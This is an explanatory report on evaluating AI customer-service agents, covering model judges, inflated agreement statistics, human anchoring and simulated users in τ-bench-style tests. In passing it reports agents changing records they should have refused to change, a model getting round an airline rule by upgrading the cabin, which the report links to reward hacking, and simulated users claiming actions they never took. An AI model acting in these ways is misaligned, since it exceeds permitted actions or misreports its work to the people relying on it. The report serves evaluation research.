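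Rejecting a run for failing any single criterion also adds false alarms. If the café adds four criteria, and each wrongly fails 5% of sound runs independently of the others, the gate will reject about 19% of sound runs (1 − 0.95⁴).

Luo and Gao describe a similar design at Meta, with separate judges for invented facts, wrong actions, broken procedures and other failures, and explicit rules for combining their verdicts on the whole conversation. Over repeated audits, the system's net detection rate for failures of the agent's own ability rose from about zero to 0.55. Meta also revised its guidelines and trained its reviewers during this period, so the improvement can't be credited to the design alone.

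Giving a judge the agent's rules can help it catch defects but also make it too strict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) covers airline and shop agents on the successor to τ-bench. Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs and found 11 in which the agent changed a record when it should have refused. GPT-4.1 mini passed at least 10 of those 11 runs, with or without the rules. Given full transcripts, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 without the rules and none with them. But it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs when it had the rules, compared with 11 when it didn't.

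Showing judges the records before and after each turn has had mixed results. In *SAGE*, Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) inserted failures into booking conversations. In a test with values that the user had never given, seeing the records lowered GPT-4.1's recall from 89% to 73%. On another dataset, it helped the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

The failures most relevant to the ordering agent are those in which the system dropped something the user had said. Of 30 such cases, judges given only the conversation caught at most 2. One judge that was also given the records caught 7, and a cheaper one caught 13. *SAGE*'s own checker, which compares the records with the conversation mostly by fixed rules, caught 17. This checker had an advantage because Khoury and colleagues used much the same rule to create these failures as to detect them. Human annotators, who also saw the records, considered only 1 of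 the 30 a failure. They may have overlooked the missing values or thought them unimportant.

The clearest support for judging more than the final reply comes from Mohammadi's refund agent. When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. Some of the faults were refunds made without the required eligibility check, similar to the café's unconfirmed order. Seeing every step and being told to check each one both helped. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

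The step-by-step judge still caught only 18% of the invented promises in the agent's replies, so having it check each step did not ensure that it checked the replies. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty. Real conversations would probably be harder to judge, since all the faults in the test were artificial and the correct runs followed one script.

A developer can catch some defects without a judge. Im also tested a program that only compares whether a task called for a change to the records with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct runs. But it missed 29 of the 53 runs with a wrong decision about a change. In most of those, a change was due, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The program would pass the flat white example, because the customer did ask for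 an order.

A more specific rule could compare the customer's declared allergies with the ingredients in the cart whenever the agent places an order. The ordering agent's gate already acts on hard-coded rules, so the developers could add this one without changing the judge. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 225 checks at the same company that runs in under three seconds without a language model. When the researchers deliberately broke one component, the overall pass rate typically fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, while the pass rate for that component's own checks fell by 25 to 91. Such checks can quickly catch a known defect that returns, but someone has to discover the defect first.

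## How agreement between judges and people gets inflated

A judge can miss most defects and still agree with people on nearly every run, because most runs are sound and both judge and people pass those. Evaluators can raise the agreement rate further through how they collect labels and score doubtful cases.

### Rare defects

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 of the café agent's runs and found a defect in 50. The judge catches 10 of the 50 and wrongly flags 10 sound runs.

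| | People find a defect | People find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge passes the run | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose people and a model judge each grade the same 1,000 runs, and people fail 50 of them. The judge catches only 10 of those 50 failures, a recall of 20%, and also fails 10 runs that people passed. The judge and the people still give the same verdict on 950 runs, so they agree on 95%. A program that passed every run without reading it would also agree with people on 95%.

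Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach if each flagged their usual share of runs but chose them at random. People flag 5% of the runs and the judge flags 2%. By chance, both would flag a run 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the time, and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 93.2%, and

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.26.

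The program that passes everything has a kappa of zero. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale that labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" agreement and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". The café's judge has "fair" agreement with people even though it misses four out of five defects.

Kappa is more informative than raw agreement, but it can't replace recall. A second judge that catches 40 of the 50 defects and wrongly flags 158 sound runs also has a kappa of 0.26. It agrees with people on only 83% of runs, so a developer who chose by raw agreement would pick the first judge, which misses 40 defects, over the second, which misses 10. But the second judge gives people far more to read, since they must check 198 flagged runs to find 40 defects, and kappa doesn't reflect that difference either.

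Kappa also changes with prevalence. For a judge with recall r and specificity s that flags a share q of all runs, when a share π of them is defective,

kappa = 2π(1 − π)(r + s − 1) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q].

The term r + s − 1 is the net detection rate, and kappa equals it when half of the runs are defective. The table shows results for a judge with 80% recall and 95% specificity as defects become rarer.

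| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 |

The judge is equally good in every row, yet raw agreement rises while kappa falls. So a developer who tests a judge on a set where half the runs are defective will report a much higher kappa than the judge would get on ordinary traffic.

Prevalence affects agreement between reviewers in a similar way. Luo and Gao point out that reviewers can agree less as their labels improve. Reviewers who pass almost everything rarely disagree, but when they start to find defects, they find different ones, and their agreement drops.

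For judges that give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often report correlation, which is unaffected by whether a judge is consistently harsh or lenient. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is 0.45. They also tested 54 models on grading answers against a reference answer. The scores of 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

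### Judges that accept nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how many missed failures a judge's accuracy can hide. In the study, 14 models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback.

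Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. A judge that recognises 96% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones is right slightly less often, about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but correctly identified only 83.8% of valid feedback. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 82%, which is lower than that of a program that labels all feedback valid. Its net detection rate is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the more typical judge. Kappa ranks the two in the opposite order, but the difference is small, at about 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for the more typical judge.

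The study concerns feedback on code, not agent runs, and its newest judges date from 2025. Some newer judges of agents err in the other direction. For example, the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful runs. But the arithmetic applies to any judge, and a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of error a judge makes.

### Labels made in sight of the model's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four policy experts, who assigned topics from a set of 20 to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's labels already shown, so every transcript was labelled once under each condition.

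Average kappa between the experts and the model rose from 0.439 to 0.715 when the experts could see the model's labels. Choi and colleagues print these figures as 43.9% and 71.5%, but they are not percentages of matching labels. The model's labels were the same in both conditions, yet its measured recall rose from 58% to 80% and its precision from 44% to 71%. The experts also worked more than twice as fast when they could see the model's labels.

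Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions biased the experts. But they had no set of correct labels, so they can't rule out that the suggestions reminded experts of topics they would otherwise have overlooked.

In an earlier stage of the study, two experts drew up a list of topics while looking at the model's list, and ended with 12 topics, mostly taken from it. Two others worked unaided and ended with 27. The final list that all four agreed on included five topics, such as policing and surveillance, that the unaided experts considered important and the model had missed. The experts had read different transcripts, so this comparison is rough. If reviewers of agent runs behave similarly, those who start from a judge's flags will tend to overlook what the judge overlooked, and the judge's recall will look higher than it is.

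Rosset and colleagues had two contractors judge each of 106 web runs on their own, before seeing the Universal Verifier's output. The contractors then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

| | Before seeing the output | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Raw agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Successes recognised | 38% | 65% |
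| Failures caught | 95% | 96% |

The contractors changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, about one in six. Of these changes, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict, and 31 of those 33 were from success to failure.

The share of failures caught hardly changed, because the verifier had already rejected nearly every run that people rejected. However, its apparent false alarms fell. The published rates imply that people considered about 30 of the 106 runs successful beforehand and about 17 afterwards, so many of the verifier's rejections that had seemed wrong now counted as correct.

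One of the paper's main claims, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, depends on these labels. The verifier's kappa was 0.58, averaged over three runs, when scored against the labels people gave after seeing its output. The contractors' kappa with each other was 0.57 before they saw the output and 0.53 after. The verifier's kappa was only 0.39 against the labels the contractors gave independently.

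The fall from 0.57 to 0.53 also illustrates the prevalence effect. Raw agreement between the contractors rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but chance agreement rose more, from about 53% to about 63%, because fewer runs were labelled successful.

Rosset and colleagues argue that the verifier helped people find failures they had missed, and one contractor's comments support this. In one run, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The contractor passed the run because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. In another, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The contractor also admitted accepting a claim about a parcel shop's services because it was plausible, then rechecked the screenshots and found no evidence for it.

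Anyone can check facts like these against the screenshots, so at least some of the changes were real corrections. The kappa of 0.39 therefore probably understates how good the verifier is. The later figure of 0.63 is probably too high, because the contractors read arguments only for the verifier's side and nothing prompted them to look again for failures that they and the verifier had both missed.

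An experiment could test whether people change their labels because the judge corrected them or because they anchored on its verdict. After people have labelled the runs independently, the evaluator would randomly divide the runs into three groups. People would review the first group again with no new information, which shows how many verdicts change anyway. For the second group, they would see the judge's real verdict and reasoning. For the third, they would see an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict. If the judge's arguments changed half of the verdicts and the opposing arguments changed 5%, most of the changes would be corrections. If both changed half, people would be following whatever they read. A separate expert who saw none of the arguments would decide which final labels were right.

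### Scoring choices that favour the judge

Evaluators also have to decide how to count cases where a person can't tell whether the agent succeeded. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4.1 judge checked individual steps that a task required, such as cancelling a particular reservation. Human annotators labelled each step a success, a failure or ambiguous, and the researchers counted every ambiguous step as agreement with the judge.

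For an agent built on GPT-5, the paper reports a kappa of 0.84 on 42 airline steps and 0.92 on 31 steps from a second collection of tasks. Across all four agents checked, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The paper doesn't report how many steps were ambiguous, so readers can't tell how much the rule raised these figures.

Counting ambiguous steps as agreement can raise kappa considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose people reach a clear verdict on 30 steps. The judge agrees with them on 18 successes and 6 failures, but passes 4 steps that they fail and fails 2 that they pass. Kappa is 0.53. Now add 10 ambiguous steps, of which the judge passes 5 and fails 5, and count them all as agreement. Kappa rises to 0.67, from "moderate" to "substantial" on the usual scale, even though there is no evidence that the judge was right on those 10. A judge is also likely to make the most mistakes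 on ambiguous steps.

Developers can also inflate agreement by tuning a judge on the same labels they later use to score it. Rosset and colleagues tuned their verifier on the 140 runs behind their headline results. It was failing runs over trivial points, such as an unproved remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, so they told it to separate minor faults from critical ones. That seems like a good general rule, but confirming it requires testing the verifier on new runs.

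Chance can also inflate agreement. The verifier writes a new rubric each time, so its kappa on those 140 runs varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. An AI research agent trying to improve the verifier further kept one change that had scored well. Kappa fell to 0.64 in a rerun with no further changes, and the researchers concluded that the earlier score had been lucky.

Keeping the best of many attempts makes this kind of luck look like progress. In the published results, the verifier's kappa has a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs. If a developer tried 32 equally good versions whose scores varied by that much, the best would score about 0.06 above the average. Rosset and colleagues reduced this error by averaging their published figure over three runs, but averaging can't remove the advantage of having fitted the rules to those particular tasks.

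Agreement also rises when a stronger reviewer settles only the disputes, as Meta does. Suppose the café's judge and reviewer agree on 950 of 1,000 runs, and the stronger reviewer sides with the judge in 20 of the 50 disputes. The judge then agrees with the final labels on 970 runs, which raises its agreement from 95% to 97%. This procedure can never lower a judge's agreement, because every run on which it agreed with the first reviewer counts as correct without further review.

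### When judges make the same mistakes

Developers sometimes use agreement between several judges as evidence that the verdicts are right. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, assesses the reliability of its three judges by their agreement with one another. Kappa between pairs ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, although Claude Opus 4.6 passed 64% of the statements it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42%. The two more lenient judges agreed most closely, but that can't show whether they are right or the stricter judge is.

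Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges make their mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

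For each pair of models, Kohli calculated *phi*, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both are always wrong on the same items. The average, φ, was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is then

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli uses phi instead of kappa because kappa mixes how often judges err with how closely their errors are related.

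The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. If nine judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, they would almost never all choose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the errors are debatable. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

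Judges' shared tendency to approve is especially damaging when failures are rare. A majority vote of the 14 judges tested by Jain and colleagues identified only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31% and still identified 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers chose four because it worked best on their labelled data, so this threshold might work less well on new data.

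Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for shared errors among 18 models from six families. Any two models will often fail together on hard questions, so joint failures are stronger evidence that their errors are linked when most other models get the question right. For each pair, the researchers estimated how often each model fails at a given level of difficulty and multiplied the two probabilities to get the expected rate of joint failure. They then checked whether the pair failed together more often than that, giving more weight to easy questions.

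Models from the same family often failed together, but so did some from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more closely a judge's errors matched another model's, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers (rank correlation of about 0.51). This result came from only three judges answering exam questions and doesn't show what caused the shared errors. The study of phone agents found no consistent leniency of this kind.

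Giving less weight to judges with shared errors brought little benefit over weighting judges by their accuracy alone. It raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2%, compared with 88.1% when the judges were weighted only by accuracy.

People and judges can also make the same errors. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't detect a failed database change that leaves no trace in the run. A person who read only that run would miss the failure as well, and so would agree with the judge.

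### When disagreement disappears

Luo and Gao report that late in Meta's audits of its reviewers, the reviewers' labels came to match the auditors' on every measure. Taken at face value, this would mean the reviewers had stopped making mistakes.

Luo and Gao reject that reading. They call the reviewers' performance "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and advise against reporting any net detection rate for them after that point. This seems right, because people working with the judge in an earlier audit had a net detection rate of about 0.6 on failures of the agent's own ability, and reviewers rarely improve from there to making no mistakes. The audit had more likely stopped being independent, perhaps because auditors had begun to confirm the labels in front of them, though Luo and Gao don't give a cause.

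Meta's figures for its judge show why this is a risk. The judge's net detection rate on those failures was about zero when first measured, even though every measure of its individual components had looked acceptable. People working alongside the judge had been making up for its mistakes. Without an independent audit, Meta would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Checks for each kind of inflation

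The easiest check is for evaluators to publish the four counts behind an agreement figure, which requires no new labels. Readers can then calculate recall and specificity and compare the judge with a program that passes everything.

| Source of inflation | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rare defects | Compare the judge with one that passes every run | Nearly the same raw agreement |
| Test set with unusually many defects | Recalculate kappa at the prevalence of real traffic | Kappa falls sharply |
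| Labels made after seeing the verdict | Score the judge against independent labels too | Much lower agreement |
| Ambiguous cases counted as agreement | Leave them out, then count them as disagreement | Large differences between the results |
| Tuning on the test labels | Fix the judge, then score it once on newly labelled runs | A drop larger than its usual variation |
| Settling only the disputes | Have someone reread a random sample of agreed cases | Defects among runs that both had passed |
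| Errors shared between judges | Calculate phi against human labels | Few effective votes, or unanimous mistakes |
| Disagreement that disappears | Give auditors some labels that are known to be wrong | Auditors confirm them |

None of these checks helps if the reference measures the wrong thing, such as whether customers were satisfied.

Rereading cases where the judge and people agree is worthwhile even when agreement is very high. In the example of 1,000 runs, both passed 940. Suppose a fresh reviewer reads a random 200 of those and finds a defect in 4. At that rate, the 940 runs contain about 19 uncounted defects. This raises the total from 50 to about 69 and lowers the judge's recall from 20% to about 14%.

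## How simulated environments test an agent

Simulation lets a developer test for a particular defect before any customer uses the agent. Whether the test exposes the defect depends on the scenario, the simulated user, the tools, the stopping rule and the grader.

### One test from start to finish

In one of τ-bench's shop scenarios, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very short.

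The language model that plays Davis receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent can't see her instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

The shop's database holds 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools that act on it enforce some of the company's rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to follow other rules without the tools enforcing them, such as the airline's baggage allowances, which vary with membership level and cabin. Which rules the tools enforce affects which defects can occur, because the agent can't break an enforced rule.

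The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so to pass the state check the agent must have returned the bottle and refunded Davis's credit card. The agent's messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two possible savings. The run fails if either part is wrong.

This kind of check works only if the scenario has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop scenario more than 40 times, then checked the ones the agent rarely or never solved for ambiguous instructions.

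Repeated runs also expose intermittent defects, because the simulated customer phrases things differently each time. In the 2024 study, a GPT-4o agent passed 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but had a less than 25% chance of passing the same task eight times in a row. If an agent makes a mistake in 20% of the runs of a scenario, eight runs have an 83% chance of showing it at least once.

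When a simulated test stops can change which agent looks best. In Wu, Luo and colleagues' *UserSWE* (2026), coding agents fix bugs while talking to a simulated developer. Claude Fable 5.1 had fixed the most bugs after one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra had fixed the most by the eighth (81.9%).

### When the user also acts

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms company to the original test. A customer whose phone has no signal has to do some of the troubleshooting, so the simulated customer was given 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone.

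In one scenario, the program turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card, and the simulated customer reports "No Service". The agent can look up the customer's account but can't inspect the phone, so it asks the customer to check the connection. The customer calls a tool that returns the phone's status. Turning airplane mode off doesn't restore the signal, so the agent has to keep looking until it finds the SIM problem. The grader checks only whether the phone has service at the end.

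Barres and colleagues built these scenarios from small parts. Each part contains a function that creates a fault, the actions that repair it, and a condition that holds once the fault is gone. A program combined parts from 15 groups into 2,285 scenarios, and the researchers selected 114 of them. The program also checked that each scenario was solvable and stayed unsolved until every repair was complete.

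To find out why agents failed, the researchers also let the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer instead, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Since the technical problem was the same, the gaps suggest that the agents had trouble communicating and coordinating with the customer.

Newer models score much higher on the telecoms scenarios. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 99.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 98.2% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 on a Japanese version. A developer whose agent passes nearly every scenario will need harder or different ones to find its remaining defects.

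### What the final state leaves out

A state check can catch an error even when the customer is satisfied. In one τ-bench run, the simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred one with an AC adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer accepted it without checking. The run failed because the database contained the wrong item. A person reading the conversation would have had to search the catalogue to notice the error.

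But a correct database doesn't show that the agent told the customer the truth. Suppose the café's agent orders the right latte but wrongly tells the customer it contains no gluten. The run passes because the order in the database is correct. Checking the agent's messages for required text doesn't catch the error either, because the messages can contain both that text and the false claim.

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. A do-nothing agent passed 6% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 38% of its airline tasks. GPT-4o, the best agent in the original study,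 passed 35% of the airline tasks.

A strict check can also reject a valid solution, as the official rules for web tasks did with 44% of successful runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which an airline customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules forbid. The expected response was a refusal. The model's solution was to upgrade the cabin first, which the rules allowed, and then change the flights. The test scored this as a failure.

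Anthropic considers the solution legitimate, but says that finding ways around intended constraints could count as "reward hacking" in other contexts. An airline might well see the upgrade as a loophole to close. The state check can't show whether the solution is legitimate, because it only compares the result with what the scenario's designers expected.

Sometimes the expected result is wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page hosted at Princeton, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Even after later revisions, Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the expected one.

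Yano and colleagues also found that the scoring program left some failures out of the results. It treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical fault, retried the run up to three times and then excluded it. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of 150 airline runs with empty replies but still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted empty and malformed replies as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, while scores for the strongest models barely changed.

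Developers can add other checks to reduce these problems. In τ²-bench, a scenario can require particular actions or set a condition in plain language, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause. In the café example, the condition could be that the customer agreed before the agent placed the order. A person or a model has to read the conversation to check such a condition, and if a model does it, the test has the weaknesses of model judges.

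UserSWE lets a model propose a changed test when an agent's repair works differently from the original programmer's, so that valid alternatives can pass. A model from another family reviews the verdict before it counts. This can keep a correct repair from being rejected, but the models could also approve a bad one.

### Replaying old conversations and inventing new ones

The simplest way to choose a simulated customer's messages is to replay those of a real customer. This *exact replay* is repeatable, but the recorded messages may stop making sense when the new agent behaves differently from the old one. For example, a café customer might have answered "yes" when the old agent asked whether to place the order. If the new agent asks at that point whether to add a croissant, replaying the "yes" adds one the real customer didn't ask for.

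At Meta, Luo and Gao use a simulated user that can adapt. Their system first extracts the original customer's requests, which they call *intents*, and the answers the customer gave. A language model then generates the customer's side of a new conversation under five rules:

- Answer a question only if the stored information contains the answer.
- Present the remaining requests one at a time.
- Keep the original tone and phrasing where they still fit.
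- Reword a message as little as possible when the conversation has changed.
- Stop once the agent has addressed every request.

The simulated user sees only what the agent says to the customer, not the agent's instructions or reasoning. A stored profile supplies invented but usable details to replace personal data that Meta removed. In the café example, the simulated customer has no recorded wish for a croissant, so it shouldn't buy one.

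Luo and Gao set four criteria for checking the simulated user separately from the agent:

- *Intent consistency*: it expresses all the original requests and adds none.
- *Persona consistency*: its questions, answers, tone and personal details match the original customer's.
- *Comprehensibility*: its messages make sense and don't reveal its own instructions or reasoning.
- *Measurement stability*: repeated runs with an unchanged agent preserve the task and give similar results.

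Luo and Gao put intent ahead of tone and wording. Stability alone is little evidence that a simulator is good, since one that reveals the same secret in every run is perfectly stable. The four criteria are sensible, but the paper's two production studies measure judges and human reviewers, so they don't show how well the simulator meets them. Luo and Gao also acknowledge that rewording can alter a customer's tone and that ambiguous or trolling messages are hard to reproduce.

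Replays can only contain requests that customers have already made. For other cases, a developer writes a task and a personality for the model to play. Meta uses these invented scenarios for spam, attempted attacks, unclear requests, unusual spelling and anxious customers. They are also useful for testing an agent before a business has any past conversations with it. However, someone must decide what to invent, and a scenario doesn't show how often its situation arises in real traffic.

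Simulated users that improvise make it harder to compare agents, because each agent may face a different user. UserSWE fixes in advance the opening request, the facts the simulated developer may reveal and the style of each turn. The model playing the developer still chooses which fact to bring up and how to word it. The styles range from a precise bug report to a vague complaint with a wrong guess about the cause, in proportions taken from 20,859 real coding sessions.

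### Planning coverage, and where it ends

A developer can plan test coverage by listing the kinds of request the agent should handle and the kinds of customer who might make them, then deciding how many runs to give each combination. Nubank's simulator, described in *Screen Before You Serve*, does this automatically from a description of the agent and its tools. It can also use past conversations to set the proportions.

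Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, propose measuring how varied the resulting runs are. One of their measures is the *entropy* of the agent's tool calls, a number that rises as the calls spread more evenly over the available tools:

tool coverage = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ / log₂ N.

Here N is the number of tools and qᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. If the café's agent has four tools and makes 70% of its calls to one and 10% to each of the others, the score is 0.68. If it used all four equally, the score would be 1. A second measure compares the sequences of tool calls in runs with the same goal, to detect tests that keep repeating one path.

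A low coverage score can show that the scenarios never test the refund tool. A high score is weaker evidence of good coverage, because an agent that calls tools at random would raise it, and a confirmed order can produce exactly the same calls as an unconfirmed one.

Measuring how varied the tests are can't reveal a situation that all of them leave out. The 2,285 telecoms scenarios combine known faults thoroughly, but they can't include a fault outside the 15 groups. Passing them also doesn't put a limit on the defect rate in real traffic, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of that traffic.

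A developer who repairs an agent until it passes a fixed set of scenarios may have made it work only in those scenarios, so it helps to keep some hidden from the developer. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) has coding agents build a customer-service agent, which is then tested with simulated users its builder could not access. The best builder's agents passed 23.9% of these tests, compared with 82.2% for reference agents written by experts.

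The way tools are simulated also limits these tests. τ-bench's tools act on an actual database of invented records, so a cancelled order stays cancelled. Nubank's simulator has no database, so a language model generates each tool's result from a partial description of the customer and rules for keeping results consistent. For example, if the agent looks up the same delivery twice, the address should stay the same unless something has changed it. Generating results lets Nubank test an agent without touching customer records, but an inconsistent result could make a sound agent appear to contradict itself.

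Neither kind of simulated tool reproduces faults that exist only in the real systems, such as a slow payment service that leads the agent to charge twice. Developers can program known errors into the simulated tools, but this won't reveal faults they don't know about. For example, Lu and colleagues' simulated exam-booking service can return an error when the agent tries to move an exam that starts within the hour or book a location in an unsupported country.

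A more realistic environment can expose defects that a simpler one can't. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which includes spoken conversations. According to Sierra's announcement, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio but only 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and poor connections. In some failures, the agent couldn't identify the customer because it had misheard one letter of a confirmation code, a mistake that can't happen in a typed conversation.

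Most of these tests also end with the conversation. Nubank runs each test in its own sandbox, with no shared state. A customer might mention a dairy allergy on Monday and order "the usual" on Tuesday. To find out whether the agent remembers the allergy, a developer would need a test that carries the agent's memory and the customer's records from one conversation to the next.

### When the simulated user spoils the test

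Even a well-written scenario fails to test the agent if the simulated user doesn't follow it. Suppose the café's simulated customer opens with "A large oat latte, please, and yes, go ahead and order it." The customer has already consented, so the agent can't place an unconfirmed order, and the chance that the defect occurs is zero in the formula for end-to-end recall.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how often simulated users fail to follow their instructions. They tested seven models as the simulated user on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with the same GPT-5.5 agent throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, based on the simulated user's instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them. Opus 4.8 then graded the runs. A simulated user counted as faithful in a run only if it met every criterion that applied.

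The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which simulator played the user. Leaving out one simulator, GPT-5.4 mini, halves the range, to between 72.0% and 79.6%. Each simulator ran each task only once, so some of the remaining variation may be chance. Even so, a developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the simulator's effect on the success rate for a change in the agent.

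The simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked for it, which accounted for 480 failures. One simulated customer began a call with his name and phone number, although the scenario was meant to test whether the agent would ask for them.

These leaks lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, and in many comparisons the rate went up. However, in successful runs with a leak, the agent made about one fewer tool call. It did less of the work the test was designed to check, and its score did not reflect this.

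Other simulated users invented events. One said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so airplane mode stayed on. Another said a picture message had been sent, although the last relevant check had failed. An agent that believes such a report may stop too soon, and a reviewer could wrongly blame the agent for the unsolved problem.

Some simulated users abandoned their goal, stopped early or accepted an outcome that their instructions ruled out. Jain and Sandhu classify these as goal deviations. There were only 134, but they lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 percentage points. Stopping early can also hide a defect, since an agent can't make a mistake at the payment stage if the user leaves before then.

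More expensive simulators were not always more faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 18 cents per conversation and was faithful in 78% of runs, while Gemma-31B cost less than 2 cents and was faithful in 85%.

The fidelity scores miss some failures. The simulated user failed to perform a required action on the phone in 54 telecoms runs, but in 23 of those it met every criterion that applied. Jain and Sandhu also measure how closely the simulated user follows the scenario, which is different from how realistic it is. Real customers often volunteer their phone numbers, for example, so judging realism requires a separate comparison with real people.

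Giving the simulated user tools was meant to make it more reliable. When Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand, they found simulated-user errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations, but only 16% of telecoms conversations, where the user had tools. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% respectively. Yet in Jain and Sandhu's tests, all seven simulators were least faithful in telecoms. The two studies used different models and criteria, but tools may explain part of the conflict, because they limit the actions a simulated customer can take on the phone but don't stop it from talking too soon.

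The simulator's errors also waste the time of developers who read failed runs. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify each failure as caused by the agent, the simulated user or the test itself. With GLM-5.2 as the agent on the Japanese shop tasks, 63 of 342 runs failed. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated user and 4 to the test. If those attributions are right, the agent caused only 37% of the failures.

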